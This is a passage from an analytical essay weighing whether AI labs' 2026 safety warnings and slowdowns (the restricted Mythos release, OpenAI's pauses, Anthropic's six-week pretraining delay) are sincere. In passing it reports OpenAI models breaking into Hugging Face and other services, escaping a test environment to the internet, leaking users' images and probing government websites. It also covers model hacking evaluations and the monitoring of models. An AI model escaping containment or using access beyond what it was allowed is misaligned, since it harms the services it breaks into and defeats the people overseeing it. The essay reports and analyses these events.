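Her other complaint did concern sincerity. In remarks that the AI Now Institute republished, she said that Anthropic served its "safety first" image by not giving the model even a limited release for independent evaluation, which also made it harder for experts to check the claims. But Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, thought the claims looked substantial and didn't see the announcement as "security theatre".

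Some independent evaluators did get access. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. Khlaaf was still right that most experts could not run such tests.

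The missing error rate became available in May. By then, Anthropic and six outside security firms had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos rated as serious, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). About 91% were real, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that only 62% were as serious as the model had judged.

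The comparison with earlier tools took longer to settle. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport pointed out that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 zero-day flaws. He also cited a test by the security startup AISLE in which small, cheap models spotted some of the same flaws as Mythos. He suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do well on a few tests. One of his readers objected that AISLE had shown the small models the faulty piece of code, often with hints, while Mythos had to search entire programs for it.

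Epoch AI's review in June partly supported Newport. It found that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that some of the surge in discoveries may have come from the money Glasswing spent on looking. But it contradicted him on turning known flaws into working attacks, where it found that Mythos was clearly a large advance. Some sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released without a disaster, was just as good. Epoch AI attributed the apparent equality partly to tests of the early version of Mythos and partly to tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

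Of the model's skills, the ability to build complete attacks has the strongest evidence behind it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability was one of Anthropic's main motives for restricting the model. They published this in May, after the announcement, so they could in principle have chosen the reason that had held up best. But the April system card had already named both finding and exploiting flaws.

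In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz believed Anthropic from the start. He argued that it had publicly shown enough bugs, and recruited enough of the world's largest technology and security companies, that a false claim would quickly have backfired. This is good evidence that the model could do roughly what Anthropic said, but weaker evidence that Anthropic withheld it out of fear, since a cynical company with a dangerous model could have recruited the same partners.

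In April, while Anthropic was withholding the model, Gary Marcus guessed in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the danger was "probably not as bad as they say", but he credited the company with "admirable restraint". He withdrew that credit when Fable 5 came out in June. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he summed up the episode as "Scare, hype, release" and noted that Anthropic's valuation had risen after the scare.

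The timing partly supports him. In its May update Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent such models from causing severe harm. It released Fable 5 about two weeks after that statement was in the news. Either the safeguards improved very quickly or Anthropic had lowered its standard, and outsiders couldn't easily tell which. Still, Anthropic had said from the beginning that wider access would depend on building safeguards, so a release with safeguards was what it had promised. The sceptical reading needs some evidence that those safeguards were inadequate.

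### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic said it restricted the model to give defenders a head start, so it is fair to ask what defenders did with it. The security company VulnCheck gave a harsh answer in November in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic was reporting 37,966 findings in open-source software but had listed only 7,349 in its public ledger. Of those, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Maintainers, the mostly volunteer programmers who look after open-source projects, had fixed 217. They had received another 4,866 reports that were not marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

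The results for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were also discouraging. In the spring Mythos had found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. By November curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 more reports from Anthropic and worked through 34. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor ones. But curl was one of the hardest tests for a new model, because programmers had already searched its code more thoroughly than almost any other, partly with AI tools.

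The count of 217 also leaves out much of the repair work. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's own figures and found that only part of the criticism held up. The ledger covers flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source projects, but not those that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than all the fixes in the ledger.

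VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. The flaws may not have been very dangerous, or defenders may have found them before attackers did, so the figure can't show whether the original warning was exaggerated.

These numbers justify criticism of the plan. Finding flaws was much easier than fixing them, and Anthropic passed some of the work of sorting real reports from false ones to the maintainers it had promised to help. A company could make that mistake just as easily whether or not its warnings were sincere. Better evidence about sincerity is that most of VulnCheck's figures come from Anthropic's own ledger, which records the company's duplicates and withdrawn reports. In October, Anthropic also admitted that its staff had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. If it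 had wanted only the headline it got in April, it would have had no need to keep publishing figures that undercut it.

### Later restrictions

Other labs soon limited access to their own hacking tools. Within days of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI was planning a security product for a small group of partners, and by June only vetted researchers, governments and corporate partners had unrestricted access to its most capable hacking models. Restricting access may be sensible, but once restricted launches are normal, a company can use one to avoid criticism, win customers who like being on a short list, and charge them more. Outsiders could learn about a company's sincerity from the next restricted release only if they knew how many customers it had turned away.

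On 30 November Anthropic went further and said it had paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety measures caught up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei also announced a six-week delay in training the next model, and described the delays as costly. The newsletter Tech Trenches, which is deeply sceptical of Anthropic, replied that the products that would earn money that quarter had arrived on schedule. Anthropic had released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. The cost of the pause therefore depends on how much better the unreleased models are, which only Anthropic knows.

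The Chinese lab Moonshot made a sacrifice that outsiders can measure more easily. The Next Web reported that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, and that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot later published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download the model and repeat the test. The 90.5% is harder to check because that would require a version trained on the removed material.

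A drop of 9.5 points is a more definite sacrifice than Amodei's "significant chunk" of a lead, but not obviously a larger one. Most customers don't want a model for attacking networks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored far above its predecessor's 33%. Moonshot could advertise both a big improvement and its own restraint in the same announcement. The removal is a better signal than a delay in one way, because Moonshot can't quietly reverse it in copies people have already downloaded.

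### Whether GPT-2 discredits later warnings

Sceptics often answer a new warning by recalling the decision to withhold GPT-2. Marcus notes that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who all went on to found Anthropic, co-wrote the 2019 announcement, and he says they have used the same tactic for seven years. This slightly overstates the link, because Dario Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2 but the strategy of withholding it came from the policy team under Clark, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, which corrects an earlier account by the same writer.

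GPT-2 seems to have been harmless. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Its partners had found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. They had also found that readers rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest version, which was already public. The broader forecast, that people would use language models to deceive others on a large scale, has held up better. Marcus himself lists mass disinformation among the harms ChatGPT has been implicated in.

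How much one false alarm should count against a company depends on how sure it claimed to be. Suppose a careful lab withholds any model that it thinks has a one-in-ten chance of doing serious harm. Even if its risk estimates are accurate, about nine in ten of the models it withholds at that level of risk will turn out to be harmless. Suppose another lab withholds only harmless models, for the publicity. A listener who starts out thinking a lab is equally likely to be either kind should lower the probability that it is careful from 0.5 to about 0.47 after one false alarm, and to about 0.26 after ten in a row. If the careful lab had claimed to be 90% sure of serious harm, a single false alarm would lower the probability to about 0.09.

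OpenAI was cautious in its 2019 announcement, listing uses that people could imagine and admitting doubt about its own decision. Anthropic was much more definite in 2026, claiming that its model had already found thousands of serious flaws. A failure to confirm this would have damaged Anthropic's credibility far more than GPT-2 damaged OpenAI's. The British tests and the checks by outside firms mostly confirmed the claim.

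People also raise false alarms about hacking tools when they have nothing to sell. Ingram writes in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, answered the Mythos announcement with quotations from 1995 about SATAN, a program that scans networks for weaknesses. One compared its release to "handing a gun to a 12-year-old", but the disaster never came. Wales offered this as a reason for calm, and it is a fair reason to doubt predictions of chaos. Ingram adds that people who cite the boy who cried wolf tend to forget that the wolf eventually came, and thinks that Anthropic oversells its models but may also be right about the danger.

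## Slowing development as evidence of sincerity

Slowing development sets a lab back more than withholding a finished model, which the lab can still use to build the next one. A lab that slows down falls behind in what it can build as well as in what it can sell, so a company that didn't believe its own warnings would have even less reason to slow development than to restrict a launch.

Slowing development is also much harder for outsiders to see than withholding a model. Outsiders know that a withheld model exists, a few of them may have tested it, and they can date its eventual launch. They can measure a delay in starting a training run only if they know when the run would otherwise have started, and usually only the lab knows that.

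"Slowing" can also mean different things. Developers first pretrain a model, a long stage in which it learns from a huge body of data. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. A lab can delay one stage while continuing the other, and its researchers can look for better methods throughout. It may therefore lose much less progress than the length of the delay suggests.

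### Declarations and pauses

On the morning of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that by the evening Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had all endorsed a slower pace. Musk's support was surprising because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

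Musk wrote "Dario is right" and Hassabis said that the details needed working through, but these endorsements didn't require either of them to slow anything down. Amodei's essay didn't commit Anthropic to slowing down alone either. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarises the plan as three steps. The labs would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace together, and the United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to letting in the evaluators. That night David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government.

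OpenAI had already slowed down by then because of an accident in July, when its models broke into Hugging Face and four other services. It stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability it classes as critical. Smaller training runs, evaluations and customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

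In late September OpenAI paused again, more widely. It stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools after one broke out of a test environment and reached the internet, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Verge. The company had also disclosed that its agents had leaked users' images and probed government websites. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

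These pauses are easy to believe in because everyone could see why OpenAI needed them, but for the same reason they reveal less about the company's larger fears. A restaurant owner who closes the kitchen after customers fall ill may be sincerely worried about hygiene, but an owner who cared only about lawsuits and inspectors would close it too. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI believes its models can break into other people's systems, but weaker evidence that Altman believes humanity could lose control of the future, as he told the Security Council between the two pauses. The breach does seem to have affected him, since he called it the first he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

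Observers disagree about whether the pauses show sincerity. The commentary *The Price of Safety Claims* (2026) compares the labs' usual warnings to flexing muscles at a launch event, and gives far more weight to the measures disclosed in August. Experts who spoke to a Russian business station about the September pause doubted that OpenAI would give its competitors time and suspected a publicity motive, according to BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026). Neither side had much to measure, since in August OpenAI would not tell reporters when its slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its normal pace, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, which relays a Guardian report.

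The monitoring described in OpenAI's August statement may be better evidence of sincerity than the two-week pause. Automated systems now watch the company's more capable models during training and testing, which OpenAI estimates takes about a fifth as much computing power as running the models themselves. That expense continues for as long as the company keeps the monitoring, long after news coverage of a pause has ended. But the estimate is OpenAI's own, and monitoring also protects the company from another embarrassing break-in.

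### Anthropic's six weeks

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models, and had therefore delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

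If that account is accurate, the delay is better evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's pauses, because no recent accident forced Anthropic into it. But, as Tech Trenches objects, nobody outside the company saw the original November date. Outsiders also won't see when pretraining begins, and Anthropic decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to start.

Archimedes, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be moving its computing power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and a gap in November could have been part of the normal cycle. But at that pace, Anthropic might equally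 have been about to start another model.

Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay however its business does. It would be very odd to leave that equipment idle for six weeks, so the company probably used it for something else, and the cost of the delay depends partly on what that was.

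The best evidence that the delay happened is that Anthropic had already told investors about it. *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the delay in the prospectus that became public on 26 October. The company said it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, and warned that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. If Anthropic had invented the delay to win praise in November, it would have been strange to disclose it earlier as a business risk.

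The earlier disclosure also makes the November announcement weaker evidence of sincerity. Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before and had given investors a narrower reason, to protect its model weights and other intellectual property from theft. Any company whose most valuable asset is a file that can be stolen would want to do that, whether or not it feared superintelligence. Amodei's essay added the aim of improving alignment, which has less obvious commercial value to a company trying to release its next model. If outsiders could see how much of the six weeks was spent on alignment, they would learn more about his fears than they can from the length of the delay.

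### Moving staff and waiting two weeks

Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Starting in April, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to Fortune (2026).

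The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the latest transfers involve around 2% of them. They may involve a much larger share of the people who know how to train a frontier model, and those people are scarce. Transfers are also harder to fake than a date on a private calendar, because the transferred employees and their former colleagues know what they work on. But transfers are easy to reverse, and moving engineers to security has the same commercial appeal as delaying a training run to prevent theft.

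The third measure is a waiting period. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants a law requiring all frontier labs to wait 60 to 90 days. The delay is meant to give people time to examine a model before it helps build its successor.

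Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model during the two weeks, so they lose only the new model's extra help. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt, and that Amodei doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of which projects used the model. The boundary is hard to draw, since an experiment on making a model follow instructions more reliably could count as alignment or as product improvement.

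### How fast Anthropic was moving

When Amodei made his September appeal, METR's researchers were measuring how fast Anthropic's AI development was progressing, with access to the company from 12 August to 29 October. They found that its models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.

Critics can fairly point out that Anthropic had just doubled its speed when its leader asked everyone to slow down. METR's estimate can't show whether the company slowed down afterwards, because most of the year it measured came before his appeal, and METR's access ended before the planned November start of pretraining.

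METR also compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had been less than frank about something it calls dangerous. But the finding weakens critics' claim that Anthropic exaggerates its models' power for publicity, since a company doing that would hardly have played down how fast they were improving.

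Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's decision to redact much of METR's evidence, saying it was commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Any company would want to protect commercially sensitive information, but one that wanted a slower industry would also want to avoid helping others speed up.

METR's work also helps explain why a six-week delay in pretraining might change so little. Its researchers attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, chiefly as an assistant to human researchers, and were confident that it did not come from faster growth in training compute. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, though people are bad at judging their own productivity. During a pretraining delay, those researchers and their AI assistants can keep working, then use whatever they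 discover when the run starts.

Even if Anthropic had stopped completely for six weeks, it would still have been well ahead of its old pace. At 1.9 times its former speed, it would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of a year as it used to make in about 87 weeks.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated how much Anthropic's measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the six-week delay postpones them by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. If Anthropic keeps up the 14-day wait for as long as AI is taking over AI research, the wait would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures are uncertain because the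 events being modeled have no precedent. The comparison is still useful because the 14-day wait acts directly on the process that METR thinks is driving the acceleration, and would apply again with each new frontier model.

Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading its report that Anthropic had probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. If she is right, Anthropic had a specific reason to be alarmed that autumn, and a two-week wait is a modest but relevant response.

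### What the share price can show

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The rise seems to weaken the case for sincerity, because an insincere company also has a reason to slow down if investors reward it for doing so.

It is hard to know how much of the rise was due to the essay. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Tech Trenches, which reports this, says the shares were up about 7% that morning. It admits that it can't isolate the essay's effect, but still concludes that "the market did not read six weeks as a cost".

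That claim goes further than the evidence allows. Investors had known since October about the delay of more than a month, so they could already have taken its cost into account when they bought the shares. On 30 November they mostly learned about other things, such as the reason for the delay, the chance of an extension and the laws Amodei wanted. The price could have risen on that news even if every investor thought the delay was expensive.

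The rise shows that the announcement did the company no obvious harm, so listeners should be less impressed if another listed company makes a similar one. But it is weak evidence of what Amodei expected to lose when he chose the delay, because he chose it before the shares were trading and the company's prospectus described slower progress as a danger to the business.

Anthropic would probably lose sales if it started its next model late. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or nearly $8 billion every six weeks. If the late start eventually reduced six weeks of revenue by a hypothetical 5%, the company would lose about $390 million. That would be a real sacrifice, but a company that had just raised $81 billion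 could easily afford it. The loss would be much smaller if Anthropic made up the time later in training.

### Too small or not real

People who dismiss the six-week delay often mix the complaint that Anthropic didn't really slow down with the complaint that it didn't slow down enough. If Anthropic didn't really slow down, Amodei misled the public and listeners should trust him much less. But he could have been entirely honest about a delay that was too short.

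Tech Trenches comes closest to saying that the delay isn't real. It describes the announcement as a repeat of what it has heard since 2019, with a new stock-market ticker, and argues that Anthropic's warnings this year have repeatedly come close to product launches and share sales. It says that it can't prove anyone timed them and doesn't need to. But a company with so many launches and financing events in a year would struggle to publish anything far from one of them, so the coincidence is weak evidence. Tech Trenches also objects that no outsider can audit the dates, which is a much stronger point, though it leaves the delay unproven rather than showing that it was fake.

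Some of StanislavKrym's readers gave reasons to doubt that Anthropic was faking. One argued that an insider would expose the company if it were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead. Another thought the company would be sacrificing its reputation for a very minor gain. Both arguments are fairly good against an outright lie, since many employees would know whether the run had been planned for November. They are weaker if Anthropic only gave a generous description of a gap that was partly going to happen anyway, because an employee might not think that worth exposing.

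Lifland accepts that the delay is real but thinks it is too short. He calls the essay a step in the right direction and supports several of the laws it proposes, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants the labs to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. Amodei thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Someone who believes that could sincerely regard a six-week delay as a serious precaution. The difference between six weeks and several years is mostly a disagreement about how hard the problem is, so not all of it is evidence that Amodei is pretending.

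Mowshowitz also criticizes Anthropic's standards without calling its concern fake. He thinks the company sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances outsiders can't easily see. He calls the safety standard it hopes other labs will copy "woefully inadequate". He noticed that in its prospectus Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and told investors that pacing was something the whole industry had to do together. A month later, Amodei told the public about measures Anthropic had taken alone. The company seems to have adjusted its emphasis to its audience, though it disclosed the training delay to both investors and the public.

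Other critics object to slowing down at all. According to Tech Trenches, the technology analyst Ben Thompson called the September proposal unrealistic and aimed mostly at political control of AI. The Indian Express reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also disagreed with it. Nvidia might sell fewer chips if the industry slowed down. Such criticism has little bearing on whether Anthropic slowed down or why, but it shows that the proposal had opponents among the companies Anthropic depends on.

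The size of a delay still matters for judging sincerity, but its financial cost to the company differs from its effect on the danger. Lifland's figure of two or three days measures the effect. A lab could lose a lot of money by launching late and hardly change when dangerous AI arrives, or it could restrict its researchers' use of a new model with little immediate loss of sales and change the date much more. Someone judging whether Amodei is sincere should ask about the cost, while a legislator deciding whether labs need stronger rules should care more about the effect.

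Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be easier to judge than the first six weeks, because this time outsiders know the planned date in advance.

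## Whether a company that believed its warnings would stop

For many critics no delay of a few weeks could settle the matter, because they think a company that believed its own warnings would have stopped altogether. This is the commonest argument against the labs' sincerity, and it runs as follows:

1. Anyone who believed that their product might kill everyone would stop making it.
2. The AI companies have not stopped making it.
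3. So they do not believe that it might kill everyone.

The labs have not stopped, since all their slowdowns have been partial or temporary. This shows that they don't believe their warnings only if a company that believed them would stop, and that premise is a claim about how frightened people behave.

Some frightened people do stop, as Kokotajlo and Coxon did when they left their labs. The labs then lose the frightened employees who think they should stop and keep those who have found a reason to continue. Founders are selected in a similar way, since someone who thought that building AI was indefensible would be unlikely to start a company to build it. Most of the frightened people inside the labs will therefore still be building AI. Suppose that one in ten sincere companies would stop and no insincere company would. A listener who starts with a 0.5 probability that a company is sincere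 should then lower it only to about 0.47 on seeing the company continue.

Some of the labs' harshest critics don't conclude that the warnings are insincere either. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, writes that anyone who expects superintelligence soon will naturally wonder if the people who sincerely share that belief and are still building it at full speed are "some kind of death cult". Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, thinks the labs could stop work on their most dangerous agents with almost no effect on revenue. If he is right about the revenue, greed explains why they continue no better than fear of AI does. He blames their futurist ideology.

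### The race defence

The labs say they keep building because a company that stopped alone would leave the field to others. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks said that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The letter that lab employees signed in July, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, concedes that one lab could pause immediately, but argues that this would mostly change who was in front. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

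In his November essay, Amodei says Anthropic is trying to start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to win staff and customers. He denies that it is rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind, which is the version of the defence his critics attack. When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

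Whichever version a company prefers, it has to believe that the world is safer with it in the race than without it.

### An illustration

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 15% if a careful company leads, 20% if that company stops alone and a rival leads, and 5% if all the leading companies slow down together. A sincere company that can't get the others to slow down should keep building, because stopping alone would raise the risk to 20%. It should also support binding limits on every company, itself included, because they would lower the risk to 5%. On these figures, a sincere company should both build AI and call for a slowdown, a combination critics often treat as a contradiction.

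The limits need to be binding because if a company slows down while its rivals secretly carry on, the risk is back at 20%. But they don't need to be perfect. If q is the chance that the rivals comply, the risk under an agreement is 5q + 20(1 − q) per cent, which is below 15% whenever q is more than a third. A company that believed these figures but refused any agreement without near-certain compliance would be demanding much more assurance than those figures justified.

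A sincere company might still object that a slowdown would delay cures for diseases. Amodei gives AI's benefits as one reason why pausing is undesirable. But if catastrophe means that everyone dies, a slowdown that reduces the risk by 10 percentage points would prevent 800 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. About 60 million people die each year. Even if advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, the slowdown would have to last more than 13 years before it caused more deaths than it prevented.

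Scott Alexander, who defends staying in the race and does not run an AI company, ranks the options in the same order as the example. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously.

### When the defence fails

The case for building alone rests on a five-percentage-point difference in risk between the careful company leading and its rival leading. If the company is wrong about its own carefulness, and the risk is 20% whoever leads, staying in the race doesn't reduce the risk. Two labs can each sincerely believe the other would be the more dangerous leader, but they can't both be right. A company can also eliminate the difference by dropping safeguards to keep up. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on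 its own*, notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

The careful company might keep building and still not lead. If it has an even chance of leading, the risk is halfway between 15% and 20%, or 17.5%, which is still lower than the 20% risk if it stops. But suppose its presence makes everyone hurry, which leaves less time for safety work and adds three percentage points to the risk whoever wins. The risk is then 20.5%, and the company would make the world safer by stopping.

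Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. If so, a company that brought that moment forward by a year would have done a lot of harm. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing pushes other companies to race. He also notes that Amodei admits a Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If that is right, Anthropic could drop back a little and keep much of its good influence while putting less pressure on other companies.

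Coxon objects that the labs have given up on the 5% option too early. In his resignation post, which Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes, he says Anthropic's staff believe nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". He calls this a "hubristic gamble" and says hurrying to solve alignment during a race should require "extraordinary confidence" that no better path exists. He thought the Hugging Face break-in had made agreements between American labs easier to reach.

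The example shows why the confidence would need to be so high. The 20% figure assumes that rivals carry on when the careful company stops, but its stopping might persuade them to stop too. If the chance of that is more than a third, stopping alone is the safer choice. The company also doesn't have to stop for good. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a lab halt its capability research on conditions it sets itself, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. Suppose a failed attempt puts the company somewhat behind its rivals and leaves the risk at 16%. The attempt is then worth making if the chance that others will follow is more than about 9%.

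Lifland puts a similar condition on the pause he wants, under which the labs would resume development only if talks with China failed. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz summarises Alexander as replying to such proposals that a global pause probably won't happen, and that companies and staff who stop unilaterally would then have thrown away the best remaining hope, a careful company with a lead. Irving answers that Alexander is mostly attacking permanent withdrawal rather than a limited pause.

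The labs could still be sincere. A company could honestly believe there is a 5% chance that its rivals would stop if it did, and on these figures it should then keep going. But it would need to have thought about that chance, and the labs say much less about it than about how dangerous their rivals are.

### A convenient excuse

A lab can use the race defence to excuse almost anything. It can cite a less careful rival when it trains a bigger model, shortens its tests or takes on a military contract, and the rival can cite the lab. Buterin compares an openly domineering American plan to win the race with Alexander's much more thoughtful plan for careful companies to stay ahead. He concludes that the two are the same in practice, because both rest on the claim that we are the good guys and so should accelerate. Mowshowitz rejects the reasoning as the old excuse that "if I don't do the evil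 thing, someone else will".

These are strong moral objections, but neither writer claims that the labs secretly think AI is safe. A lab can sincerely believe a poor excuse, though a defence that could justify anything the lab did is not evidence of its sincerity.

It is also suspicious that the people who find the race defence convincing tend to be those who profit from it. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* argues that the industry has persuaded itself, and much of Washington, that nobody can stop AI. That belief would be convenient for someone with shares in a lab. Alexander supports the defence without having such a stake, though many people who share his fears criticise him.

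### Pledges that depend on everyone else

Anthropic turned the race defence into a conditional promise in June. *When AI builds itself* says that if there were systems to check whether other developers had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if those at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It adds that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. It concedes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build.

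A conditional promise doesn't commit a company to anything if the condition will never be met. Daily Sabah reported that observers thought Anthropic's condition was nearly impossible to meet any time soon. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) called the company's willingness to take part vague and pointed out that Anthropic released Fable 5 five days after publishing the proposal. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, when Amodei repeated the call for coordination in September, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Washington and Beijing have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit what anyone may build.

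On the figures above, a company that believed its warnings but expected its rivals to ignore it would offer a conditional pledge and refuse an unconditional one, so the condition isn't in itself a sign of bad faith. But a company that didn't believe its warnings could offer the same pledge just as easily.

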